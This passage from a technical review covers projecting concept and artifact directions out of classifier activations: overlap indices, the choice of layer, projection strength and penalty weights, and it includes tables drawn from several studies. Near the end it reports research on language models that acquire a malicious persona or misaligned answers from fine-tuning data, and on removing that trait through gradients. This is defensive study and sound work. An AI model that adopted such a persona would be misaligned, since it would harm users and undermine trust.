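Deng and colleagues report both the effect of a projection and an index of overlap, which for two classes is the squared cosine between d and the attribute direction. They measured the index on networks trained with six methods, most of which aim to reduce reliance on spurious attributes. The table covers networks that detect blond hair, with gender as the attribute, and networks that tell land birds from water birds, with the background as the attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of class and attribute that the network classifies least accurately.

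| Training method | Index, hair, ResNet-18 | Worst-group accuracy, hair, ResNet-18 | Index, hair, ResNet-50 | Index, birds, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: ordinary training | 0.40 | 43.9% | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| LfF: stresses examples that a biased network gets wrong | 0.68 | 58.7% | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| JTT: trains again with more weight on earlier errors | 0.61 | 81.1% | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| DFR: retrains the last layer on balanced groups | 0.50 | 80.6% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
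| DebiAN: uses a second network to discover biases | 0.51 | 64.4% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GroupDRO: minimizes the loss of the worst group | 0.47 | 86.3% | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Many of these overlaps are large. If w were parallel to d, an index of 0.90 would mean that projecting out the gender direction removes 90% of the average gap between blond and other hair. But the index is a poor predictor of how robust a network is to the attribute. Across the six ResNet-18 networks, we calculate a rank correlation of 0.03 between the index and worst-group accuracy.

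Deng and colleagues warn that class composition alone can produce a high index. They also compute a new direction for each network, so two values in the table may differ because the direction changed rather than because the classes moved.

The projection test sets the component along the attribute direction to zero and keeps the head fixed. It measures the change in accuracy separately for images with and without the attribute, then reports the absolute difference between the two changes. For one of the hair networks trained with JTT, this difference was 55.5 points, so accuracy in at least one group must have changed by about 28 points or more.

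This number doesn't measure how much the projection lowers accuracy. It would be zero if both groups lost 30 points, and because it is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. Setting the component to zero rather than to the clean mean may also shift every margin by a constant. Deng and colleagues don't plot the result against their index.

A training penalty on the squared cosine, meant to reduce the overlap, left the worst-group accuracy of an otherwise ordinary network at 37.8%, compared with 38.3% without it. A penalty on the share of variance along the attribute direction reduced the index to 0.025, but worst-group accuracy was still only 39.5%. Bringing the average activations of men and women together within each hair class raised it to 61.1%. The cosine penalty did help another method, LfF, raising its worst-group accuracy from 50.9% to 62.8%. Each figure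 comes from a single training run. The results concern reliance on the attribute more than damage to clean images, but they show that a low overlap doesn't by itself mean a network has stopped using the attribute.

### Loss against overlap across many directions

We found no study that plots the clean accuracy lost to a projection against the artifact vector's cosine with d or w across many vectors. The closest studies test related interventions, and their results differ on how useful the cosine is.

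*AI Engram* (2026) removed one class at a time from a trained image network and measured the accuracy lost on the others. Classes related to the removed one, as maple and oak trees are, lost 0.80 points on average, while unrelated classes lost almost nothing. Among related classes, the loss rose smoothly with the cosine between the class means. We would hope to find the same relationship for artifacts, but the paper removes whole classes with a softer operation than P-ClArC, and the losses are small.

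The training penalty of Deng and colleagues produced a similar pattern. After reducing the gender signal in a hair network, they trained linear classifiers to detect other attributes from the network's activations. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points for lipstick and 9.8 for heavy makeup, both strongly correlated with gender, and didn't fall for narrow eyes, which are almost uncorrelated with it. Across the 11 attributes other than gender, we calculate a rank correlation of 0.83 between the strength of an attribute's correlation with gender and the accuracy lost. The correlations with gender are between labels, though, and correlated labels don't necessarily have similar directions in the network.

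Absolute overlap values may not carry over from one network to another. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) removed concepts such as "dog" or "castle" from image-generating models. Within each model, removing a concept did more damage to its neighbors when its activations overlapped more with those of other concepts. But the overlap score for "castle" was 0.27 in one model and 0.72 in another. The paper calls its correlations for five additional concepts descriptive because they aren't individually significant.

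The most extensive negative result comes from language models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added directions for behaviors such as thoroughness to the activations of three models and scored the effect on 67 behaviors. The cosine between two behaviors' directions explained at most 19% of the variance in held-out side effects, and the best alternative similarity measure reached 23%. Whitening worked best in two models and the ordinary cosine in the third.

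Cosine overlap is an imperfect predictor partly because it is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the behavior it affected. In image classification, the accuracy lost could similarly depend on the classifier head's sensitivity and the width of the margins, so equal cosines could lead to quite different losses.

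The cosine predicts much better when less varies between the cases compared. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared 14 directions for the same concept within one language model. It used each direction's cosine with the difference of means, together with a curve of the direction's side effects, to predict how strongly the direction would steer the model. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all six combinations of concept and model, although the predictions were consistently too low in one of the models. This result concerns the intended effect and not the damage, but it suggests testing overlap within one network before comparing networks.

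Low overlap between concept vectors doesn't guarantee a harmless projection either. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) projected CAVs out of the final activations of three pretrained image networks and measured accuracy on images without the concept. Vectors from a linear SVM separated the concepts best and overlapped least with one another, but projecting them out still reduced accuracy on these images somewhat. They often did worse than vectors built with sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of rarely active features. This comparison measures overlap only between CAVs, and an artifact vector can be orthogonal to every other artifact vector and still point along d.

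*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss can remain after retraining the head. On car images in which both the background and a nearby object were spurious cues, a linear classifier on CLIP's activations was 81.2% accurate overall. After an orthogonal projection removed bias directions that a language model had proposed, a newly trained classifier reached 73.8%. Using the true biases instead raised this only to 76.6%. The paper reports a cosine of 0.58 between the two bias directions but doesn't report their cosines with the class direction, so the result doesn't test whether overlap predicts the loss. The test images also contain the spurious cues, so some of the loss may come from the new classifier relying on what remained of them after the projection.

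### A measurement procedure

Testing the prediction requires projecting out many vectors in one network, one at a time, and separating the effect of the angle from that of the reference point. The following procedure uses stored activations, so most of it needs no further training of the network.

1. Use separate images to estimate v, to estimate d and to measure accuracy. Sharing images creates overlap by chance. Suppose a layer has 512 numbers with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and s and d are orthogonal and 4 units long. If each group mean comes from 100 images and the same clean class 0 images serve for both v and d, the two estimates will have a cosine of about 0.2.

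2. Estimate v from images of one class or from pairs, so that class composition can't add d to it. Check its alignment with the change that the artifact causes, both for single images and for the average. If alignment is poor, the overlap of v says little about the artifact.

3. For every pair of classes, compute the cosines of v with d and with w, and the cosine between w and d. Together they give the predicted share of the average gap lost, including its sign. If the head is nonlinear, use the gradient of the margin, averaged over clean images, in place of w. Compute the whitened overlap too if there are many more images than dimensions.

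4. Project out one vector at a time, with the reference point at the average of the clean class means, each class counting equally. Measure clean accuracy with the head fixed, then after refitting only its offsets, then after retraining it. The accuracy that new offsets recover was lost to a constant shift, and the further gain from retraining shows how much the old weights were unsuited to the remaining signal.

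5. Record the accuracy of each class and the change in the margins, and compare overall accuracy with that of a constant prediction. Margins still show differences between vectors when accuracy hardly moves or has already collapsed. They also help with small test sets, since a loss of half a point is less than one image in 167.

6. Repeat this for many vectors in the same network and layer, including different artifacts, filters and patterns for each, and random directions as a baseline. Plot the loss against the squared cosine with d, the share predicted from all three cosines, and the whitened overlap. Then fit each relationship to all the artifacts except one and predict the loss for the one left out.

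## The choice of layer

An overlap measured at one layer doesn't apply to the next. Each layer recomputes the activation, so the same band-aid moves it by a different vector, and the classes differ along different directions. A later cut also leaves fewer layers in the head. The choice of layer therefore affects how much class evidence lies along v.

### Why overlap changes with depth

Early layers of an image network mostly encode colors and edges, while later ones encode textures, parts and objects. Pahde and colleagues therefore say that the best layer depends on the concept. Simple concepts such as color belong to earlier layers, and band-aids to later ones. A band-aid and a mole can both be brownish and have sharp edges, so they may activate many of the same early channels. A later layer may have channels that respond only to band-aids, which would bring v closer to a right angle with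 d.

Nicolson and colleagues illustrate this progression in a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs. They generated images that maximize the dot product with the CAV for "car" at successive layers. The images contained box-like shapes at earlier layers and recognizable parts of cars at later ones. Projecting out the CAV from an earlier layer could therefore affect any box-like object.

The risk in late layers is that a network that treats the artifact as evidence for a class has merged the artifact and class directions. If the artifact adds s to the activation and the head is linear with weights w, the artifact changes the margin by wᵀs, so w can't be orthogonal to s if the head relies on the artifact. But the class-mean difference d can still be orthogonal to s, so it is only a hypothesis that the network merges s with d.

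Nicolson and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained networks on synthetic images of colored shapes and varied how often red and triangular went together. The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs was slightly positive when only triangles could be red. When every triangle was red as well, it approached the cosine between repeated estimates of the same CAV. However, the images used to estimate the "red" CAV in that case contained only triangles, so the estimate would have mixed the concepts even if the network had kept them separate. A better test would be to train several networks with increasing correlation between artifact and label, estimate v from the same image pairs in each, and plot its cosine with d at every layer.

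### The gradient as a local readout direction

In a ResNet, the score-change formula is exact after the last block, where only average pooling and one linear layer remain. After an earlier layer, the gradient g has to stand in for w, and it differs from image to image. An exact version of the formula uses ḡ, the gradient averaged over the straight line from a to h(a):

m(h(a)) − m(a) = −(ḡᵀv)(vᵀ(a − z))

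Suppose the margin is max(0, a₁ − 2), where a₁ is the component along v, and the reference value is 1. For an image at a₁ = 5, the gradient is 1, so the gradient at the starting point predicts a change of −4. The true change is −3, because the margin stops falling once a₁ reaches 2. The average gradient along the line from a₁ = 5 to a₁ = 1 is 0.75, which gives the correct change of −3.

Averaging signed gradients over images can also hide damage. If moving along v raises the margin for half the images and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the average is zero, even though projecting out v may change every prediction. Reporting the average of (gᵀv)² as well is safer.

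The same reasoning gives a check across layers. Suppose adding an artifact to an image changes the final margin by Δ and the activation at layer l by s_l. Then ḡ_lᵀs_l = Δ at every layer, where ḡ_l is now the gradient averaged over the line between the activations with and without the artifact. The artifact's total effect is therefore the same whichever layer we choose, and only its geometry relative to the class evidence changes.

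Measured CAVs often fail this check. Nicolson and colleagues computed the share of a class's images with gᵀv > 0, a standard test of whether a concept supports a class. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognize melanoma, the CAV for a ruler in the photograph appeared to support melanoma at one layer and count against it at a later one. Linear classifiers detected the ruler about equally well at both layers. The ruler's effect on the output can't have two signs for the same image, so at least one of the vectors or local gradients must misrepresent it. In their ResNet-50 for everyday photographs, the sign at a quarter or more of the layers differed from the sign at the rest for 13 of 96 combinations of concept and class.

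### Why a vector doesn't transfer between layers

Nicolson and colleagues also prove that this inconsistency is hard to avoid. Let f map the activations of one layer to those of a later layer. A vector u in the earlier layer has the same effect as a vector t in the later one if, for every activation a,

f(a + u) = f(a) + t

Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives f′(a + u) = f′(a), so f must be a linear function plus a function that repeats with period u. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. For example, a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns a move from 2 to 3 into a change of 1, but a move from −0.5 to 0.5 into a change of only 0.5.

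So even if an artifact adds the same s to every image at one layer, it will generally add different amounts to different images at the next. P-ClArC's assumption of a single artifact direction can hold at one layer and fail at the next, so we have to estimate v and z and check their alignment separately at each layer.

### What later layers do with the remainder

If we project out an artifact after an early layer, many later computations can undo the projection. Suppose the artifact adds s = (1, 0.2) to the activations and we project out v = (1, 0), which removes 96% of the squared length of s. If the next layer outputs five times the second coordinate, the artifact changes that output by 1 with or without the projection.

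Later layers can also rebuild a signal that no linear estimate detects. Suppose every band-aid adds 1 to the first number of the activation, and light band-aids also add 1 to the second number while dark ones subtract 1 from it. If both kinds are equally common, the difference of means is (1, 0). After we project it out, images with and without band-aids have the same average activation. But two ReLUs in the next layer can compute the absolute value of the second number, which is 1 for a band-aid of either kind and 0 for an otherwise identical clean image.

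One option is to edit the network at more than one layer. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues describe LEACE as changing the activations on all layers, whereas P-ClArC changes them at one. Repeated editing leaves later layers less information from which to rebuild the artifact, but each edit can remove more class evidence.

Projecting out an artifact at a late layer doesn't guarantee success either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports pruning the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer of a melanoma classifier, that responded to red skin, band-aids or rulers. This is equivalent to projecting out 40 coordinate axes with a reference value of zero. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, so there was no collateral damage overall. But the pruned network remained highly sensitive to the artifacts, and adding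 a reddish hue still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. The remaining 472 neurons evidently carried enough of the red-skin signal to affect the predictions.

### Projection in convolutional layers

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions with a list of channel values at each. After the last block of a ResNet-18, the grid usually has 7 × 7 positions and 512 channels, or 25,088 numbers in total. We can project in two ways:

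- A channel vector has 512 entries, and the projection applies it separately at all 49 positions.
- A map vector has 25,088 entries, and the projection treats the whole grid as one long activation.

The choice can change the overlap completely. Suppose an artifact adds a channel pattern u at the four corners of the grid, and two classes differ by the same pattern at nine central positions. As map vectors, the artifact and the class difference are orthogonal because they occupy different positions, so projecting out the artifact leaves the class difference intact. Projecting out the channel vector u at every position removes both. Average pooling discards position, so after pooling both point along u, with a cosine of 1, and projecting out the artifact also removes the class difference.

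Map vectors work only when the artifact stays in place. If a band-aid appears on the left in the estimation images and on the right in a new photograph, it may change the activations in orthogonal directions, in which case the projection removes nothing. Map vectors also have many more entries to estimate. Nicolson and colleagues, who use map vectors, found that individual CAVs for "striped" were stronger at some positions than at others, and that the pattern depended on the comparison images. It disappeared only when they averaged many CAVs.

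Dark corners and borders in skin photographs are better candidates. In the melanoma network, the CAVs for dark corners gave most weight to the corners at earlier layers. At later layers, the corners stood out less, and classifiers detected both artifacts less accurately. The CAV for dark borders gave most weight to the top edge. Randomly flipping the estimation images made this CAV more accurate but hardly evened out its weights.

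If only average pooling and a linear layer follow the chosen layer, applying a channel projection at every position has the same effect on the scores as projecting the pooled activation, so the linear-head formula applies directly. If nonlinear layers follow, the scores can depend on each position differently, so we need gradients for the whole grid.

A similar choice arises in a vision transformer, which represents an image as a list of tokens, usually one per patch plus one that summarizes the image. Attention copies information between tokens, so projecting the artifact out of the patch tokens in a late block leaves any artifact information already copied into the summary token. Pahde and colleagues avoided this problem by correcting their Vision Transformer at its last fully connected layer.

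### Results at different depths

Patterns aligned better than filters with the artifact's true change at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, while filters separated the images better. Pahde and colleagues also repeated the RR-ClArC correction after each layer, for the timestamp in ISIC2019 and the raised brightness in hand X-rays. On attacked images, the pattern consistently did better than the filters in the layers near the output.

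For their main results, they corrected VGG16 after the 11th layer for these two inserted artifacts and after the 12th for the real band-aid. With the pattern, the band-aid correction raised attacked accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79, a much smaller gain than for the timestamp, and lowered clean accuracy from 0.83 to 0.82. Because the artifacts differ as well as the layers, the comparison doesn't show which layer is better.

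The layer-by-layer comparison covers only attacked accuracy, so it doesn't show which layer has the least collateral damage. It also involves fine-tuning. If the layers before the cut stay frozen, a later cut leaves fewer weights to adapt, so its effect depends on both the layer's geometry and the capacity of the remaining network.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared layers more directly, although they replaced activations instead of projecting out a direction. They paired each image with a version that lacked a misleading cue, such as the water behind a land bird. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's positions with those from the cue-free version and measured how much of the cue's effect on the class score disappeared.

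The cue's signal first spread to other positions, and later the replacement stopped working. For both a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, the median depth at which it stopped working was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The best layer before this depth gave worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than the best layer after it.

They then trained a module to predict the cue-free activations from the surrounding positions, so the correction no longer needed a cue-free image. The table gives accuracies averaged over the two architectures. "Aligned" images are those whose cue agrees with the label.

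| Correction | Birds, aligned | Birds, worst group | Cars, aligned | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 75.8% | 98.3% | 47.7% |
| Cue removed from the image itself | 93.0% | 85.7% | 90.7% | 63.8% |
| Best single layer on validation data | 96.9% | 91.4% | 96.1% | 73.9% |
| Layer chosen for each image | 97.2% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 77.3% |

Some loss on aligned images is expected, because the cue helped the network there. Editing the image itself caused a larger loss, which suggests that correcting as early as possible isn't always least harmful, though image editing can also introduce its own flaws.

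A channel projection might not fail at the same depth. Because it acts at every position, it can still reach a cue that has spread across the grid, provided the cue keeps the same channel direction, but it also reaches the class evidence at those positions. Wang and Lu's results are therefore a good reason to test middle layers, but they don't establish which layer is best for P-ClArC.

### Choosing a layer on validation data

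Overlap can narrow the list of layers, but the final choice should depend on accuracy after the projection. We suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose candidate layers from the whole depth of the network, for instance one after each block and one just before the linear head. Include the option of no correction. Wang and Lu's method can also leave an image uncorrected, and removing that option lowered aligned accuracy from 96.9% to 95.3%.

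2. Estimate v and z afresh at each candidate layer, as in the measurement procedure above. In convolutional layers, try a channel vector first, and add a map vector if the artifact always appears in the same place.

3. Use v's alignment and its cosines with d and with the gradient to identify layers where the projection is likely to miss the artifact or to be costly.

4. Apply the projection at one layer at a time, without retraining. Measure clean and attacked accuracy on the validation images, for each class separately. If a layer has good alignment but attacked accuracy doesn't improve, later layers may be amplifying or rebuilding what remains.

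5. Decide in advance how much clean accuracy you can afford to lose, overall and in the most important classes. Among the layers within that limit, choose the one with the highest attacked accuracy. If a share q of images will contain the artifact in use, whatever their class, you can instead maximize (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × attacked accuracy.

6. Report the result for the chosen layer on separate test images. With 500 validation images and a true accuracy of 85%, chance alone gives a standard error of 1.6 points. If 13 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best would appear about 2.7 points better than it really was. Using the same images for every layer makes the errors correlated and the bias smaller, but doesn't usually eliminate it.

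## Partial projection and the number of directions removed

The projections considered so far remove an image's whole displacement along the artifact vector. We can also remove only a share of it:

h_α(a) = a − α v vᵀ(a − z)

The projection strength α runs from 0, which leaves the activation unchanged, to 1, which is ordinary P-ClArC. For a linear head, the image's margin changes by

m(h_α(a)) − m(a) = −α(wᵀv)(vᵀ(a − z))

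If the artifact shifts activations by s, a partial projection of strength α reduces the artifact's effect on the margin by α(wᵀv)(vᵀs) and the average class gap by α(wᵀv)(vᵀd). Both reductions are proportional to α, so their ratio is always vᵀs/vᵀd, and changing α cannot remove more of the artifact per unit of class signal lost.

A partial projection, with α below 1, doesn't erase any information, because a later linear layer can divide the component along v by 1 − α and restore the original activation, apart from a constant. A head retrained without regularization would do this, so partial projection is useful only when the head is fixed. In that case, it makes the head less sensitive to v.

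### Accuracy at different strengths

The margins change in proportion to α, but accuracy doesn't, because it depends on how many images cross the decision boundary. In the earlier two-class example, the cosine between v and d is 0.6 and the reference point z is at the mean of class 0. If the artifact shifts every activation by 5 along v, a partial projection reduces the artifact's effect on the margin by 3α and the average class gap by 1.44α.

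| α | Clean accuracy | Class 0 with artifact | Class 1 with artifact | Attacked accuracy, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 100.0% | 57.9% |
| 0.5 | 96.2% | 72.1% | 99.9% | 86.0% |
| 0.75 | 93.2% | 93.8% | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 99.4% | 75.8% | 87.6% |

Raising α from 0 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points and raises accuracy on class 0 images with the artifact by 56 points. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points and raises accuracy on those images by only 5.6. By then, most of the class 0 images are already classified correctly again, while more and more class 1 images are being misclassified.

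Accuracy on attacked images from both classes peaks at about 96% near α = 0.8. At full strength, it equals accuracy on clean images because the projection completely removes the artifact's shift.

The range of α that works well depends on the overlap. In this example, the average class 0 image with the artifact returns to the correct side at α = 0.33, and the average clean class 1 image stays on the correct side even at α = 1. If the cosine is 0.9, the average class 0 image with the artifact returns at α = 0.56, but the average clean class 1 image crosses to the wrong side at α = 0.62. No α then classifies more than 58% of both groups correctly.

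A smaller α helps partly because the reference point z is badly placed. With z midway between the classes, a full projection gives 94.5% accuracy on both clean and attacked images, about as good as α = 0.75 in the table. It therefore makes sense to correct the reference point or the head's offset before tuning α.

### Choosing α from the table

We can choose α by the same rules we use to choose the layer. The table gives α = 0.5 if we accept a loss of up to 2 points of clean accuracy, and 0.75 if we accept up to 5 points.

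*MANCE* (2026) uses a similar rule to compare methods that erase a concept in steps. It limits the accuracy lost on a second, "control" concept and picks the step within this limit that leaves the least information about the erased concept. It measures that information by training a new nonlinear classifier to detect the concept. For choosing α, attacked accuracy with the original head is the better measure, because a sufficiently flexible new classifier could detect the artifact equally well at every strength below 1.

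The best projection strength depends on how often the artifact will appear, because that frequency determines how to weight the two accuracies. Of the four strengths in the table, no projection is best if fewer than about 5% of images contain the artifact, α = 0.5 is best between 5% and 23%, and α = 0.75 is best above 23%. A full projection is never best, since α = 0.75 has higher accuracy on both test sets. These thresholds assume that all errors are equally serious and that the artifact is equally common in both classes.

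We know of no published experiment that varies α in P-ClArC and reports both clean and attacked accuracy. The closest evidence comes from *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which blends the weights of an image generator with those of a copy trained to forget a concept. Over most of the range between the two, a classifier still recognizes the concept in nearly 100% of the generated images. At a threshold that depends on the concept, the recognition rate suddenly drops to 0%.

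Partially projecting activations can produce a similar threshold when the head is fixed, although it is a different operation from blending weights. If the noise in the two-class example were a quarter as large, accuracy on class 0 images with the artifact would rise from 14% at α = 0.25 to 99% at α = 0.5. A coarse search could miss such a threshold, so steps of 0.1 or smaller are worth trying. A finer search takes little extra computation because the activations need to be computed only once.

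### The penalty weight in RR-ClArC

RR-ClArC has no α, but the weight λ on its penalty plays a similar role. For a linear head, the penalty is λ(wᵀv)². Suppose we train the head by minimizing the mean squared error plus this penalty. Let w₀ be the best readout direction without the penalty and C the covariance of the training activations. The solution is

w_λ = w₀ − [λ(w₀ᵀv) / (1 + λκ)] C⁻¹v, with κ = vᵀC⁻¹v

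The penalty reduces the head's sensitivity to v from w₀ᵀv to w₀ᵀv/(1 + λκ), removing a share λκ/(1 + λκ), which corresponds to α. This share is 0.5 when λ = 1/κ and 0.75 when λ = 3/κ, and it approaches 1 only as λ grows without limit.

Unlike α, λ doesn't mean the same thing at every layer, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply all activations by 10, κ becomes 100 times smaller, and we need a λ 100 times larger for the same effect. A penalty weight that works at one layer may therefore be far too weak or too strong at another.

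Partial projection is equivalent to subtracting a multiple of v from the head's weights w and adjusting the offset. The penalty instead subtracts a multiple of C⁻¹v, which reduces sensitivity by the same amount with the smallest possible increase in squared error on the training data. In the two-number example, both methods give the same readout direction at full strength, because only one line is orthogonal to v. Training on balanced clean images would also refit the offset. In larger layers, the penalty can shift weight to other directions that carry class evidence.

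Fel and colleagues consider a linear head on fixed activations and seven penalties that measure its reliance on v in different ways, for instance by the gradient or by the change in score when the component along v is deleted. Each penalty equals c(wᵀv)² for some positive constant c. They prove that if some head achieves the lowest possible task error while ignoring v, every positive λ gives the same set of best heads, whichever penalty is used.

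The condition holds in the experiment with land and water birds, because either the bird or the background can separate the training classes. With a frozen DINOv2 and a linear head, all seven penalties gave a worst-group accuracy above 95%, and training on projected activations did about as well. But when v carries class evidence that the best head needs, no head meets the condition, and λ sets the trade-off between task error and reliance on v. The penalty weight therefore matters most when we would expect projecting out v to reduce accuracy.

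Values of λ are also hard to compare between penalties because the constant c differs. For the gradient penalty, c is 1, and for the deletion penalty, it is the mean squared component along v. If that mean is 25, λ = 1 with the deletion penalty is as strong as λ = 25 with the gradient penalty.

Fel and colleagues also point out a difference between training a head on projected activations and using a penalty. With projection, the training loss doesn't depend on the head's weight along v, so this weight keeps its initial value. If the network is then used without the projection, the old reliance on the artifact returns. A penalty changes the weight itself, so the network doesn't need a projection after training.

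Dreyer and colleagues found that, in real networks, accuracy on images with the artifact rises with the penalty strength λ up to a point and then falls. Attacked accuracy has a similar peak in the table above, but the cause may be different because fine-tuning changes many weights at once.

### Removing a direction from the gradients

A recent theorem gives a limit on how much task signal a projection removes, but it concerns gradients during fine-tuning, not activations. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, study language models that pick up an unwanted trait from their fine-tuning data, such as a malicious persona from examples of insecure code. They first fine-tune the model normally and take the strongest single pattern in the resulting change to each weight matrix. Then they start again from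 the original model and remove this pattern from every gradient:

g → g − ⟨g, S⟩S

Here g is the gradient for one weight matrix, S is the pattern scaled to length 1, and ⟨g, S⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. By the theorem, the projection removes nearly all of the gradient's spurious part and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of its task part, where the average task gradient is spread over r independent patterns. With 25 equally strong patterns, the projection removes at most a fifth of the average task gradient's length.

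The paper also uses the symbol α, but for the size of the spurious part of each example's gradient. It always applies the projection at full strength.

The limit assumes that the trait adds the same pattern to every example's gradient, that the task is spread about evenly over many patterns, and that the trait's contribution is much larger than the task's. Together, these assumptions ensure a small overlap between S and the task, so the theorem doesn't help when we suspect a large one. If the task involves only one pattern, the limit is 100%.

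If the mean activations of ten classes are equally far from one another, the squared variation between them is spread equally over nine orthogonal directions, so projecting out any one direction removes at most a ninth of it. But projecting out the direction that connects two of the means makes those two identical, so the limit on the average loss doesn't hold for every pair of classes.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also compared removing the trait from gradients with removing it from activations. They fine-tuned a small language model on subtly wrong medical advice, which made 2.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The task score, from 0 to 5, measured how closely the model's medical answers followed the style of the training data.

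| Correction | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Direction removed from activations when the model is used | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| Pattern removed from gradients during fine-tuning | 0.5% | 2.28 |

Removing the direction from activations nearly halved the task score, while the gradient method left it unchanged. The gradient method only prevents the model from learning new reliance on the trait, so it keeps whatever the original model already used that direction for. For the same reason, it can't repair a trained classifier that already relies on a band-aid without repeating the training that introduced the reliance.

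### Removing more directions

The number of directions removed also measures a correction's strength. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses this number as its main setting and reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. But the number alone poorly predicts how much class signal is lost, because the effect of removing each direction depends on which ones were already removed.

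In the three-dimensional data set of Bareeva and colleagues, the loss from projecting out each artifact depends on the order of removal. For a head parallel to d, projecting out the first artifact removes 3.5% of the average class gap, and then projecting out the second removes another 57%. In the opposite order, the second artifact removes 40% and the first another 20%. The total is 60% either way, but a plot of the loss against the number of artifacts removed would look very different.

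Bareeva and colleagues made such a plot for VGG16 on the ten-class set of synthetic birds. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% with no artifacts suppressed to 4.6% with all ten suppressed. When they suppressed artifacts only in images where a detector found them, clean accuracy was 87.6%. When they corrected only images that the network assigned to class 0, the class with the artifacts, it stayed at 91.8%.

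Projecting out each artifact does not necessarily lower accuracy by about 9 points. Bareeva and colleagues list the cosines for EfficientNet-B0, where the squared cosines of the ten artifact vectors with the mean of class 2 add up to 4.3. If the vectors were orthogonal, the sum could be at most 1, so they must overlap heavily with one another. One of them captures 81% of the squared length of this class mean, so the other nine can add at most 19%. If VGG16 is similar, a few artifacts may cause most of the accuracy loss, and the order in which they are projected out would determine the shape of the curve.

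Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Kumar and colleagues tested, removes more than one direction because one usually isn't enough. As Fel and colleagues show, the weights it projects out are a filter, and removing a filter leaves part of the difference between the group means, which another linear classifier can use. In the earlier example with a noise correlation of 0.9, the filter has a cosine of 0.74 with the artifact's true direction, so 45% of the squared difference between the means remains after the first step. That layer has only two dimensions, so a second step would remove everything, including the class signal.

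Projecting out the pattern removes the whole difference between the means in one step, leaving none for a second linear classifier to use. Holstege and colleagues list this as a separate method, mean projection, alongside LEACE and a method that trains the projection directly against a linear classifier.

Each INLP step with a new direction removes one dimension, so a 512-dimensional layer is empty after at most 512 steps. The class signal can disappear much sooner: on the synthetic text of Kumar and colleagues, accuracy fell to 50% within 20 steps. Removing 20 random directions from a 512-dimensional layer would remove only about 4% of the average class gap. INLP removes more because its classifiers keep finding directions that carry task features.

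More linear steps also don't remove information that linear classifiers can't detect. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE to a middle layer of DINOv2 while training the whole network. Linear classifiers could then hardly detect the background at that layer, but a nonlinear classifier still detected it almost perfectly, and linear classifiers could detect it again within two layers.

To compare corrections that use different numbers of directions, we can combine both kinds of strength by scaling the multi-artifact projection's change by α. For a head parallel to d, this removes α times the share of the average class gap that the full projection removes. In the three-dimensional data set, projecting out both artifacts at half strength removes 30% of the gap, less than the 40% lost by fully removing the second artifact alone. Plotting clean and attacked accuracy against the share of the gap removed,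 instead of the number of artifacts, would show whether removing an additional direction lowers accuracy more than its overlap predicts.

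## Directions built to avoid class signal

For a fixed artifact vector v, changing the projection strength doesn't change how much artifact signal we remove per unit of class signal. To improve that ratio, we have to change v itself or the form of the projection. Any linear projection that deletes a single direction has the form

r(a) = a − u fᵀ(a − z), with fᵀu = 1

We measure how much of the artifact an activation contains by taking its dot product with f, then subtract that amount along u. P-ClArC uses v for both f and u. If the artifact adds a shift s to activations, the edit reduces the artifact's effect on a linear head's margin by (wᵀu)(fᵀs) and reduces the average class gap by (wᵀu)(fᵀd). We therefore want fᵀs to be large and fᵀd to be small.

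Orthogonalized concept vectors and joint subspace estimation are attempts to find a better v for the ordinary projection. LEACE and SPLICE instead use different vectors for f and u.

### Orthogonalized concept vectors

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* estimates the patterns of many concepts together and penalizes overlap between them. If the unit-length vectors are the rows of a matrix M, the objective is

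L = L_pattern + γ‖MMᵀ − I‖²

L_pattern is the usual squared error in predicting the activations from the concept labels. The entries of MMᵀ are the cosines between pairs of vectors, so the second term sums the squared cosines of all pairs. The weight γ scales this term, and an extra factor can put more weight on chosen pairs, such as the most entangled ones.

The method assumes that each concept has a direction at right angles to all the others. If the weight γ is too large, the vectors become orthogonal but no longer point toward their concepts. The paper tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. It measured how often an image with a concept lies further along the concept's vector than an image without it. Weights between 0.0001 and 1 made the vectors orthogonal and slightly improved this score, but much larger weights lowered it sharply.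 The score measures separability but not whether the vectors align with their concepts.

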